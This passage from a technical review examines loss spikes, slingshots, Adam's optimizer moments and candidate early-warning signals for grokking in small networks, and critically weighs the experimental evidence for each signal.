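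In practice, developers treat spikes as faults. *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, rolled back only for wide spikes, which it called malignant, though it judged them by their shape and not by test loss. During the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest run, 69% of spikes fell on abandoned branches. One of these spikes took the loss from 0.9 to 5.4, but when the developers resumed from about 2,000 steps earlier, the run covered the same stretch without a spike. The model therefore didn't need that spike to keep training, which counts against the idea that large spikes mark necessary reorganizations. Loss curves alone can't settle the question, which would require testing what the model could do on the spiked branch and on its replacement.

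## Adam's instabilities and second moment before grokking

On small arithmetic tasks, one kind of loss spike tends to coincide with new abilities. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on modular division, using Adam without weight decay. It fitted the training equations by about step 300, but accuracy on held-out equations started to improve only after step 100,000. The training loss kept spiking long after the network had memorized its training data, and held-out accuracy tended to jump at the spikes. If those spikes cause grokking, any signal that predicts them also predicts generalization.

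### The slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues call one cycle of this behaviour a slingshot. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its last-layer weights begin to grow quickly while the loss stays close to zero. Then the network abruptly misclassifies some training examples and the loss spikes. The weights stop growing, and after a plateau the cycle starts again.

To find out when the rest of the network changes, they measured how far the output $h$ of each layer moved in one step, relative to its size:

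$$\frac{\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}.$$

The measured change in internal representations was small while the last layer grew, and it jumped when the growth stopped. The representations therefore change mostly in bursts around the spikes, which makes slingshots better candidates for internal reorganization than most loss spikes. But the measure doesn't identify a circuit, and a burst could also be damage followed by repair.

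Thilak and colleagues tracked the curvature along Adam's update $u$, which is $u^\top H u/\lVert u\rVert^2$, on four arithmetic tasks. It rose sharply and briefly as the last-layer weights levelled off, which is too late for a warning. Bai and colleagues also found that curvature rises too late to warn of ordinary Adam spikes. The last-layer weights do start growing early, but Thilak and colleagues give no rule for how long the growth lasts.

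Slingshots also produce false alarms when used to forecast generalization. A vision transformer trained on 1,000 small photographs went through five clear slingshot cycles, though the researchers expected no generalization from so little data. With more photographs, the best test accuracy usually came after the first slingshot, but at some settings it came before.

### What ε does to slingshots

Adam adds $\epsilon$ to $\sqrt{\hat v}$ to avoid dividing by zero. The default of $10^{-8}$ is negligible early in training, but once the loss is near zero, the gradients can be just as small. Thilak and colleagues therefore varied $\epsilon$ on modular division. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. At the largest value, $10^{-5}$, they saw no slingshots and no sign of generalization after 500,000 updates. Only networks with slingshots grokked in this sweep.

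Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient) and RMSProp. In all three, $v$ gives less weight to older squared gradients. Slingshots did not appear with Adagrad, whose $v$ never falls, or with stochastic gradient descent, which has no $v$.

These results fit the idea that slingshots cause grokking, but raising $\epsilon$ also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small. Suppose the gradient on one weight is steady at $10^{-8}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam moves the weight by $\eta/2$ per step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, it moves the weight by about $\eta/1000$, so 500,000 updates cover the same distance as 1,000 with the smaller $\epsilon$. The network may therefore have failed to grok because its weights had almost stopped moving. The comparison with plain gradient descent has the same weakness, since its steps also shrink with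 the gradient.

A cleaner experiment would remove the slingshots and leave Adam's steps otherwise alone. That became possible once researchers found out where slingshots come from.

### Rounding error as the source

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the loss depends on how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. Call this lead the margin $m$. The loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}),$$

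and the gradient on the correct score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1.$$

Both formulas add a tiny number to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to exactly 1 when that number is below about $6\times10^{-8}$, which happens once the margin passes about 16.6.

For example, let a network give the correct answer a score of 9 and two wrong answers a score of $-9$ each. The loss should be about $3\times10^{-8}$, and the gradients on the three scores should be $-3\times10^{-8}$, $1.5\times10^{-8}$ and $1.5\times10^{-8}$, which sum to zero. A standard 32-bit implementation returns a loss of zero and a gradient of zero on the correct score. It still returns the two small gradients on the wrong scores, because their small numerators are never added to 1 and so aren't rounded away. As a result, the three gradients no longer sum to zero.

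*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse. It suggested that the missing gradients might shrink Adam's second moment and so set off slingshots, but left the question open. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by keeping the network in 32-bit precision and computing only the loss in 64-bit, and the slingshots disappeared. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) rewrote the loss so that the small number is not lost, and the slingshots disappeared even with the loss computed in 32-bit.

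The unbalanced gradients also explain why the last layer grows. Liu and colleagues show that these gradients push the last layer's weights and the features it reads in opposite directions, and that each push strengthens the other, so both grow exponentially. Meanwhile, most gradients are close to zero, so $v$ decays. Eventually the growth reduces the margins of a few examples to below 16.6, and their missing gradients return all at once. Adam then divides those gradients by a $\sqrt v + \epsilon$ that has become very small.

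Liu and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting step for one weight, with $\eta = 10^{-3}$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The gradient before the spike is about $3\times10^{-9}$, and the returning gradient is at least $1.19\times10^{-7}$. One step later,

$$m = 0.9\,(3\times10^{-9}) + 0.1\,(1.19\times10^{-7}) \approx 1.5\times10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt v = \sqrt{0.95\,(3\times10^{-9})^2 + 0.05\,(1.19\times10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-8},$$

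and the update is about $4\times10^{-4}$ (here $m$ is the first moment again). The updates they measured at a spike clustered at plus and minus $4\times10^{-4}$, up from an average of about $10^{-5}$ beforehand. The estimate works less well for the quiet period. A steady gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ would give updates of about $2.3\times10^{-4}$, far larger than the measured average.

A decaying $v$ comes before each slingshot, as it does before the spikes Bai and colleagues studied, but it adds little as a warning. Liu and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent as soon as the loss reached exactly zero, with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon = 10^5$, and the spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam. Once $\sqrt v$ is far below $\epsilon$, Adam's step is close to $\eta/\epsilon$ times the first moment, whatever the exact value of $v$. The second moment matters again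 after the spike, when it grows and allows Adam to recover, whereas gradient descent diverged permanently. A training loss of exactly zero is enough to show an observer that slingshots are possible.

Liu and colleagues also argue that slingshots are unrelated to the stability limit, because the Hessian shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident. But Adam's limit applies to the preconditioned Hessian, and dividing by a $\sqrt v+\epsilon$ of about $10^{-8}$ can make a very small curvature large again. Their experiment with a narrow network trained at both precisions is stronger evidence. In 64-bit precision, the late spikes vanished and the early oscillations remained, so the two kinds of instability can occur in the same run with different causes.

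### Grokking without slingshots

The main objection to slingshots as a general cause of grokking appears in the original paper, where Thilak and colleagues report that with suitable weight decay, the same transformer generalized about as well and much sooner, without clear slingshots. Rescaling the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length also gave stable training and similar generalization. They suggest that keeping the weights bounded may matter most. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* points out that Nanda and colleagues had also shown that grokking doesn't require slingshots.

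The corrected loss allows a test that varying $\epsilon$ could not. Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with each version of the loss on addition modulo 31, using weight decay. With the standard loss, it had repeated slingshots and ended at 94% test accuracy on average. With the corrected loss, it reached 100% and grokked sooner on all five random seeds. On $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, the two versions had similar test accuracy up to 61%. Around step 1,250, the standard version spiked and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected version continued to 85%. This second comparison used an unusually small $\epsilon$ of $10^{-16}$, but it shows a network generalizing without weight decay or slingshots.

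*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) adds a case in which Softmax Collapse can't occur, because the loss is squared error and has no softmax. A network with one hidden layer grokked addition modulo 97 at about step 12,700 without weight decay and at about step 13,400 with the strongest weight decay tested.

These findings don't make the original correlation an accident. Liu and colleagues reproduced it on modular division, where test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They think the spikes help by pushing the network into new regions of weight space. Barron and colleagues give a more specific explanation for networks that normalize activations before the output and use no weight decay, as those in the early experiments did. In these networks, larger weights leave the output scores unchanged but make each update smaller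 relative to the weights. A slingshot enlarges the weights, so it acts as an unplanned cut in the learning rate, and a researcher could schedule such a cut directly.

Their analysis also clarifies the role of $\epsilon$. In a confident network, the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. Adam's rescaling keeps the step near full size while the gradient is well above $\epsilon$, and the step fades once the gradient is below it. With weight decay pulling the other way, the margin stops growing near

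$$m^* \approx \log(1/\epsilon).$$

At the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. At $10^{-7}$, it is 16.1, just below the limit, and the standard loss settles without spiking. Without weight decay, the margin keeps rising, which may be why Liu and colleagues found that slingshots became rarer at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ but disappeared only at $10^{-5}$.

Slingshots are even less likely to be useful for watching a language model. A visible spike requires nearly every example in a batch to collapse together, and random batches usually prevent that. When Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in highly predictable phrases, while the other tokens kept supplying gradients. Computing the loss at lower precision would lower the limit, to a margin of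 about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Slingshots come long after memorization. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked whether a much earlier signal, oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps, shows which runs will later generalize. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with full-batch AdamW. In one run, the model memorized its training data, half of the equations, before step 300 and generalized at about step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would have given more than 6,000 steps of warning.

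Their measure treats the loss curve as a signal, like a sound recording. After removing the slow downward trend, they use the Fourier transform $\mathcal F(L)$ to split what remains into frequencies $\omega$, and add up the energy:

$$m_0 = \int |\mathcal F(L)(\omega)|^2\,d\omega .$$

Up to a constant factor, this equals the energy of the loss summed over time, so it measures how widely the loss swings around its trend. If the loss follows a sine wave with amplitude 0.1, its variance is 0.005, and halving the amplitude cuts the variance to a quarter of that. A related quantity, $m_2$, weights each frequency by $\omega^2$, so fast oscillations count more.

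The link to the optimizer comes from gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate

$$\dot L = -\lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ddot L = 2\,g^\top H g .$$

The slope of the loss curve therefore gives the squared gradient norm, and its second derivative gives the curvature along the gradient, scaled by that squared norm. If these relations held in real training, the loss curve, which everybody already records, could replace measurements that need more compute. But the first equation also implies that the loss never rises, so it can't oscillate under gradient flow. The oscillations must come from finite steps, which the derivation leaves out, and AdamW also doesn't follow the gradient directly.

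The evidence is two heat maps covering a range of learning rates and weight decays. One shows the spectral energy of the first 400 steps, and the other shows validation accuracy at step 10,000. The maps look alike, but Notsawo and colleagues give no threshold, no count of correct and incorrect predictions, and no test on new runs. The direction of the relationship isn't clear either, since they note that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without producing generalization.

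A simpler explanation for the resemblance is also possible, which is that the learning rate and weight decay affect both the early loss curve and the final accuracy. Both settings are known before training starts, so a rule using only them might predict the outcome equally well. Comparing runs that differ only in random seed would test whether the oscillations add any predictive information.

Oscillations would at most show whether a run will generalize, not when. Notsawo and colleagues estimate the timing separately, by fitting a formula that doesn't involve oscillations. In it, the step at which a run generalizes falls as a power of the fraction of equations used for training. They also count every run that generalizes as grokking, even if there was no delay. The method could still save time in a search for good settings, which was their stated purpose, but it hasn't been shown to forecast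 a delayed reorganization.

### The proposal that $\sqrt v$ must grow first

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, give the second moment a much more direct role. They propose that a network can't settle into the generalizing solution until $\sqrt v$ has grown large enough. Their starting point is the stability limit for gradient descent, with Adam's effective step size $\eta/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$ in place of $\eta$:

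$$\lambda_{\max} < \frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpness of the solution. They argue that memorized answers occupy a flat region, which satisfies this easily. The generalizing solution is sharp, because it depends on waves that must line up precisely. Early on, $\sqrt v$ is too small for Adam to be stable there. Fluctuating gradients, including slingshots, then raise $v$ until the inequality holds and the network generalizes.

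If this were right, $v$ would be an excellent early warning, because it would climb towards a definite threshold during the long delay.

They tested the idea on networks with two hidden layers of 128 units that learned addition modulo $P$. They trained the networks using full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and weight decay of 0.1. For $P = 41$, the network took roughly 200,000 steps to generalize, and the solution's sharpness was 721 times what they call the initial stability limit.

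The factor of 721 is less informative than it seems because it compares the solution with an initial limit that may never have applied during the run. That limit, $2\epsilon/\eta$, is the right-hand side of the inequality with $v$ set to zero, but Adam does not begin training in that state. At the first step, bias correction makes $\hat v$ equal to the squared gradient, and an untrained network usually has large gradients, so the second moment probably starts high and falls as the network memorizes. The factor also leaves out momentum, which raises Adam's limit nineteenfold at $\beta_1 = 0.9$, as the derivation for loss spikes showed. Including momentum reduces the factor to about 38.

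The inequality also treats $v$ as a single number, though every weight has its own. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 10 and a $\sqrt v$ of 1, while another has a curvature of 0.01 and a $\sqrt v$ of 0.0001. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their preconditioned curvatures are 10 and 100, so the second weight poses the greater risk of instability. Dividing the larger curvature by the average $\sqrt v$ gives only 20. Averaging is especially risky here because Acharya and Dhakal found that Adam's scaling factors spanned several orders of magnitude at the moment of generalization.

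Calling $v$ "gradient variance" is also a problem because full-batch training has no sampling noise for $v$ to measure, and a steady gradient raises $v$ just as a fluctuating one does. A rise in $v$ means only that gradients have grown, and they could have grown because the network was already reorganizing. Mehendale and Chopra found that the gradient norm in their one-hidden-layer network peaked just after test accuracy reached 95%. Since $v$ is a running average of squared gradients, it would rise with the norm and come after the transition.

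The experiments with $\epsilon$ also count against the proposal. By the inequality, raising $\epsilon$ should help, because it raises the limit directly, without any growth in $v$. Acharya and Dhakal argue that grokking fails at high $\epsilon$ because the limit never rises, but the limit is already high there. In their sweep, intermediate tasks did best near $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, well above the value at which Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots and grokking vanish without weight decay. That result fits the inequality, but not the claim that $v$ has to grow.

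Their results for different task sizes fall into three regimes.

| Modulus $P$ | Number of equations, $P^2$ | What happened | Explanation from Acharya and Dhakal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 23 | Fewer than 529 | No generalization within a million steps | The network can't represent the task's frequencies |
| 29 to 59 | 841 to 3,481 | Delayed generalization, slowest at $P = 41$ | $\sqrt v$ has to grow |
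| 67 and above | 4,489 or more | Almost no delay | Memorizing so many answers takes too much of the network |

The middle regime is the only one in which $v$ is supposed to control the timing. The amount of data could explain the whole pattern more simply, since the number of equations grows with $P^2$ and Power and colleagues found that networks grok later with less training data. The explanation for the smallest tasks is also hard to reconcile with another of Acharya and Dhakal's experiments, in which networks failed when the embedding had too few dimensions for the modulus. A shortage of dimensions should hurt large moduli first.

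They also added random noise to ordinary gradient descent, which raised test accuracy to 60–80% but never produced full generalization. This suggests that noise alone can't replace Adam's rescaling, but the experiment doesn't test whether $\sqrt v$ has to cross a threshold.

Finally, they did not forecast the outcome of any new run. To do so with the inequality, they would have needed the sharpness of the generalizing solution, which they measured only after training had found it. A usable alarm would require estimating that sharpness in advance, perhaps from earlier runs on the same task, and then predicting the step at which new runs generalize.

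### Adam's moments after grokking

Direct measurements of Adam's moments in a grokking network are rare, but Mehendale and Chopra made them in the one-hidden-layer network described above, which they trained with full-batch AdamW using $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Across 15 random seeds, test accuracy reached 95% at about step 12,600, and they measured the moments at three later points.

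| Training step | Weights with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ below $\epsilon$ | Median $\sqrt{\hat v}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 87% | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | $7.3\times10^{-10}$ |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | $6.1\times10^{-10}$ |

The earliest measurement comes more than 7,000 steps after the network grokked, so the table can't show whether $\sqrt v$ rose beforehand. With the median $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at step 20,000, the right-hand side of Acharya and Dhakal's inequality is only about 20% higher than it would be with $v = 0$, and by step 100,000 the difference is 6%. The network still kept perfect test accuracy throughout, so a large $\sqrt v$ was not necessary for staying in the generalizing solution.

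This is evidence against a general rule, but the proposal could still hold for other networks. Mehendale and Chopra used squared error and quadratic activations and divided the output by 128, and their loss may be much flatter than the one Acharya and Dhakal studied. Entering a solution could also require a larger $\sqrt v$ than staying in it.

The late measurements show that the second moment can stop having a meaningful effect on Adam's updates. When $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is far below $\epsilon$, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a base learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$, here $10^5$. Mehendale and Chopra confirmed this by replacing AdamW with gradient descent with momentum at step 20,000, using a matching learning rate. The first layer's effective rank, roughly the number of directions its weights use, ended at 103.8, compared with 104.8 under AdamW.

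Changing $\epsilon$ had a larger effect than changing the optimizer. From the same starting point, the effective rank ended at about 118 with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and about 95 with $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$, while test accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases. An optimizer setting could therefore trigger an alarm based on the structure of the weights even when the network's answers have not changed.

The saved checkpoints did not include the optimizer state, so Mehendale and Chopra had to rebuild it by training for 1,000 more steps from each one. Testing whether $\sqrt v$ rises before grokking in this network would require recording each weight's second moment from about step 8,000, when training accuracy was already near 98%, to step 12,600. The same recordings from networks that memorize random labels, and so have no rule to find, would show how often $\sqrt v$ rises without later generalization.

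## Averaged gradients and weight norms as forecasts of grokking

Unlike the second moment, Adam's first moment, $m$, shows whether successive gradients agree in direction. Once a network has memorized its training data, its gradients are small and differ from batch to batch, so they mostly cancel when averaged into $m$. If a general solution is slowly forming, each gradient should also contain a small component that points the same way. That component doesn't cancel, so $m$ should grow as the gradients begin to agree, possibly before accuracy improves.

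How well this works depends on the length of the average. Suppose the gradient on each weight is a steady part $s$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An average with decay $\beta$ keeps all of $s$ but shrinks the noise to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

| | Decay 0.9 (Adam's default) | Decay 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective window, $1/(1-\beta)$ | 10 steps | 100 steps |
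| Noise left in the average | $0.23\sigma$ | $0.07\sigma$ |
| Growth in the average's length when $s$ rises from 0 to $0.1\sigma$ | 9% | 73% |
| Steps to cover half of a lasting change | 7 | 69 |

The length of a single gradient would grow by only 0.5% in this example. Adam's stored $m$ shows the change slightly better, and the 100-step average shows it clearly, but tens of steps late. A monitor would have to store that longer average separately, which takes as much memory as $m$. It would also have to rule out the simpler possibility that the gradients have only become larger, because that raises the average even if their directions are no more consistent.

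### GrokFast's average as a detector

GrokFast, a 2024 optimizer modification, keeps a running average of the gradients with decay 0.99 and adds it to each gradient to make grokking happen sooner. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) used the average only as a detector, without adding it to the gradients. Golwala compared it with the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, and with a new measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR).

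ILDR describes how the network represents held-out examples just before its output layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of example $x$, and let $\mu_c$ be the average representation of the examples whose correct answer is $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{ILDR} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of answers}}{\text{average of } \lVert \phi(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2 \text{ within each answer}}.$$

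A high ratio means that examples with the same answer lie close together and far from the rest.

In the main experiment, a one-layer transformer learned multiplication modulo 97 from eight random seeds. Each alarm compared a signal with its value at step 3,000, using a threshold that Golwala had chosen on a separate seed. The start of grokking was the first check at which held-out accuracy exceeded 95%. A negative lead in the table means the alarm came after grokking.

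| Signal | Alarm condition | Early alarms | Mean lead (steps) | Range (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR | Above 2.5 times its baseline | 8 of 8 | 950 | 500 to 1,300 |
| Weight norm | Below 75% of its baseline | 0 of 8 | −450 | −900 to −200 |
| GrokFast's gradient average | Below 50% of its baseline | 3 of 8 | −1,862 | −6,500 to 2,300 |

ILDR clearly did best and the gradient average worst. But the experiment doesn't test whether gradients start to agree before grokking. According to Golwala, the average should rise as generalization begins and fall as training converges, but the alarm is triggered by a fall, so it should come late. The three early alarms are weak evidence because all came at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline. The average was probably temporarily high at step 3,000.

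The ranking by lead time also depends on the task. A network learning to compose permutations of five objects grokked at step 20,200. The ILDR alarm came at step 5,400, the weight norm alarm at 7,600 and the gradient average alarm at 7,700, all more than 12,000 steps before grokking. This was a single run, and alarms that early may have little to do with grokking. Golwala included no networks that failed to grok for comparison, so the false alarm rates of all three signals are unknown.

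ILDR also has an advantage over the other two because it uses held-out examples and their correct answers. Anyone who has these can measure held-out accuracy directly. In five further runs, accuracy 200 steps after the ILDR alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, where guessing would give about 1%. Generalization was therefore visible soon after the alarm, and part of ILDR's lead comes from dating grokking to when accuracy reaches 95%. An alarm set at 10% accuracy might have come nearly as early with less computation. One ILDR evaluation took as long as 41 training steps, while computing the weight norm took a tenth of a step.

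Other measures of a network's representations change much later. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix. In feedforward networks learning modular arithmetic, the rank kept falling for more than 10,000 steps after grokking, and its value at grokking was three to five times its final value. In a transformer, adding normalization layers reduced the share of the compression complete by the grokking step from 87% to 25%.

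### A formula for when grokking will happen

The weight norm is more useful for estimating how long grokking will take than for signaling that it is about to start. Weight decay shrinks the weights at a fairly predictable rate, and it strongly affects when small transformers grok. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to grok modular addition from 1,090 epochs to 83. With weight decay below about 0.016, most runs did not grok within the training budget.

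Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turn this into a forecast. Let $V$ be the squared norm, the sum of all squared weights, and let $\lambda$ now stand for weight decay. If the gradients were negligible, each step would multiply every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and therefore multiply $V$ by about $1-2\eta\lambda$. Starting from its value at memorization, $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$, the squared norm would decay exponentially and reach a threshold $V_\star$ after

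$$\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\mathrm{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

steps. This is a first-passage time, the time a changing quantity takes to reach a threshold.

Under AdamW the gradients aren't negligible, because Adam rescales even small ones into sizeable steps. These steps add to the norm, which levels off above zero. Truong and colleagues fitted the decline anyway and found that it ran at about a quarter of the simple rate. They put that slowdown into a constant $\kappa$, which gives

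$$T_{\mathrm{grok}}-T_{\mathrm{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\mathrm{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

Here $T_{\mathrm{mem}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{grok}}$ are the steps at which training and validation accuracy reach 99%.

The formula needs two constants from earlier runs. Truong and colleagues calibrated it on ten runs with $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 1$ and modulus 97, all of which grokked. They took $\kappa = 0.252$ from the rate at which the norm shrank, and set $V_\star = 2{,}501$, the median squared norm when validation accuracy first reached 50%. The formula also needs $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ from the new run itself, so it can't give a forecast until that run has memorized its training data.

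At the calibration settings, a one-layer transformer had a $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ of about 11,900. The formula then gives a delay of

$$\frac{\log(11{,}900/2{,}501)}{2\times 0.252\times 0.001} \approx 3{,}100 \text{ steps}.$$

In one set of runs with these settings, transformers memorized the training data by about step 200 and grokked at about step 3,000. This method predicts when a network will grok, unlike the early loss oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues studied, and it makes the prediction almost as soon as the delay begins.

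### How far the formula transfers

The 46 test runs differed from the calibration runs in learning rate, weight decay, architecture or modulus. Each row of the table adds runs to those in the row above.

| What differed from the calibration settings | Test runs | Mean error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.002, or weight decay from 0.097 to 2 | 26 | 17.7% |
| Also feedforward networks, with different weight decay | 34 | 18.0% |
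| Also moduli of 53, 67, 89 and 113 | 46 | 23.3% |

An error of 18% is impressive when the delays vary 41-fold and grokking time varies by about 20% between seeds at the calibration settings. But the test is narrower than it appears from the table. Every test run used AdamW on modular addition. Four of the ten calibration runs already used feedforward networks, so the second row doesn't show transfer to an unseen architecture. The predictions were worst when the modulus changed, with an average error of 38% across those 12 runs and nearly 70% at modulus 53.

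Truong and colleagues don't compare the formula with a simpler rule that ignores the norm, but their results allow a rough comparison. Consider a rule that predicts grokking at step $3/(\eta\lambda)$, which is step 3,000 when $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. Its predictions differ from the median grokking time by an average of 23% across the nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay in the first row. Across the four new moduli, its error is 30%, compared with 38% for the formula. Medians smooth out differences between seeds, so the comparison somewhat favours the simple rule. Even so, most of the formula's success seems to come from the learning rate and weight decay, which are known before training starts, and measuring $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ seems to add little.

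The test also included only runs that grokked, so it gives no false alarm rate. At $\lambda = 0.01$, networks did not grok within 50,000 steps, which fits the formula's predicted delay of about 300,000 steps if $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ is similar. The formula can't hold for all networks, because it predicts that a network without weight decay never groks, and Mehendale and Chopra's network did.

Truong and colleagues also tested whether a shrinking norm causes grokking. They held the norm fixed after memorization in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three unmodified runs did. But shrinking every weight by 10% at memorization, which should have made grokking happen about 420 steps sooner according to the formula, produced a median delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later.

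Their explanation is that the weights must also change direction. In runs that grokked, the weight vector had turned about 47 degrees from its direction at memorization, compared with about 12 degrees in the six that failed. Uniform shrinking doesn't turn the vector. This explanation is tentative because each group had only three runs, but it fits the idea that the norm is a timer for a slower change in the weights.

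It may also explain why Golwala's weight-norm alarm was late. In the one-layer transformers that Truong and colleagues studied, $V$ had fallen to about a fifth of $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ by the time of grokking. Golwala took the baseline at step 3,000, when much of a similar decline had probably already happened, and then waited for the norm to fall by another quarter.

### Cascades in the gradient

A weight norm summarizes the weights and ignores how the gradient is spread over them. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrowed a model of earthquakes to study that spread. The procedure treats each weight as a point in a random network of links, which has nothing to do with the neural network's own connections, and then simulates a cascade:

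1. Mark the weights whose gradients are in the top 10% by size.
2. Move 30% of each marked weight's gradient to its neighbours, in equal shares.
3. Mark any weights now above the original cutoff, and repeat for up to 20 rounds.
4. Count all the transfers. The total is the size of the cascade.

Wang repeated this for models with different numbers of parameters, $N$, and fitted the largest cascade size to $N^D$, where $D$ is the cascade dimension. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the largest cascade if $D = 1$ and multiplies it by 2.3 if $D = 1.2$. Independent random gradients give a $D$ of about 1.

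Wang first trained networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The cascade dimension was 0.90 before accuracy jumped and 1.20 afterwards. The networks trained on all four possible inputs, so the jump was a sudden improvement in fitting the data rather than delayed generalization.

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) then studied real grokking in transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters that learned addition modulo 59. This time, $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang suggests that both kinds of network are drawn towards $D = 1$ at the transition. Because $D$ moved in opposite directions in the two, an observer using it as an alarm has to know beforehand which way it will move.

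The crossing also describes what happens at the transition, and an observer couldn't see it during training because finding it requires knowing when each run grokked. Models of different sizes grokked at very different times, so Wang lined up the runs by their grokking times before fitting $D$. When the fit used ordinary training time, no clear crossing appeared.

Wang reports that, 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, the cascade dimension of runs that grokked separated from that of runs that didn't. At epoch 100, it was about 1.02 for runs that grokked and 1.75 for runs that didn't. This comparison uses ordinary training time, so in principle it could support a forecast.

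$D$ can't yet forecast grokking in an individual run because it comes from a fit across models of several sizes. The comparison is also uneven because the runs that grokked had six chosen model widths, while the others included every width available. This difference could itself change the fitted value. Wang set no alarm threshold and counted no false alarms. To use $D$ on a single large training run, developers would have to train a family of smaller models alongside it and still need to know how the smaller models' timing relates to that of the large one.

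### A test that counts false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) give the clearest account of false alarms among the methods in this section, in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and recorded the log-probability that each network gave to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples. They then fitted a linear rule for how the distribution of these log-probabilities changed within each 500-step window. Their signal, the residual, is the error of this fit, which is large when the outputs change in a way the linear rule can't describe.

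Several alarm rules were tested on five runs that grokked within 6,000 steps and 12 that did not. Each rule compared the residual with a baseline for that run.

| Alarm condition | Grokking runs with an early alarm | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times the baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
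| Above 20 times the baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues had chosen the middle rule in advance. The 95% interval for its median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the same rule raised no alarms, so it missed all five runs that grokked. Wang and colleagues conclude that the residual can help locate periods worth inspecting, but decline to call it a universal early warning.

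Norms did much better at separating whole runs. Wang and colleagues ranked 22 runs by the highest value each signal reached, then scored how well each ranking separated the runs, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. The total weight norm scored 0.98, and the size of its changes scored 0.99. The residual scored only 0.41, though it reached 0.93 on the 17 test runs when they ranked those by alarm score instead. But a run's highest value is known only after training ends. In a separate test of timing, the norm alarm never went off, while the residual gave an early alarm in three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps.

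The norm's high score may also be less informative than it looks, because the runs differed in weight decay, which directly changes the norm. Runs with a weight decay of 1 typically grokked, and those with no weight decay did not grok within 6,000 steps. Weight decay alone might therefore separate the runs about as well as the norm does. It also predicts the timing better than the residual does, since runs with a weight decay of 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of only 361 steps.

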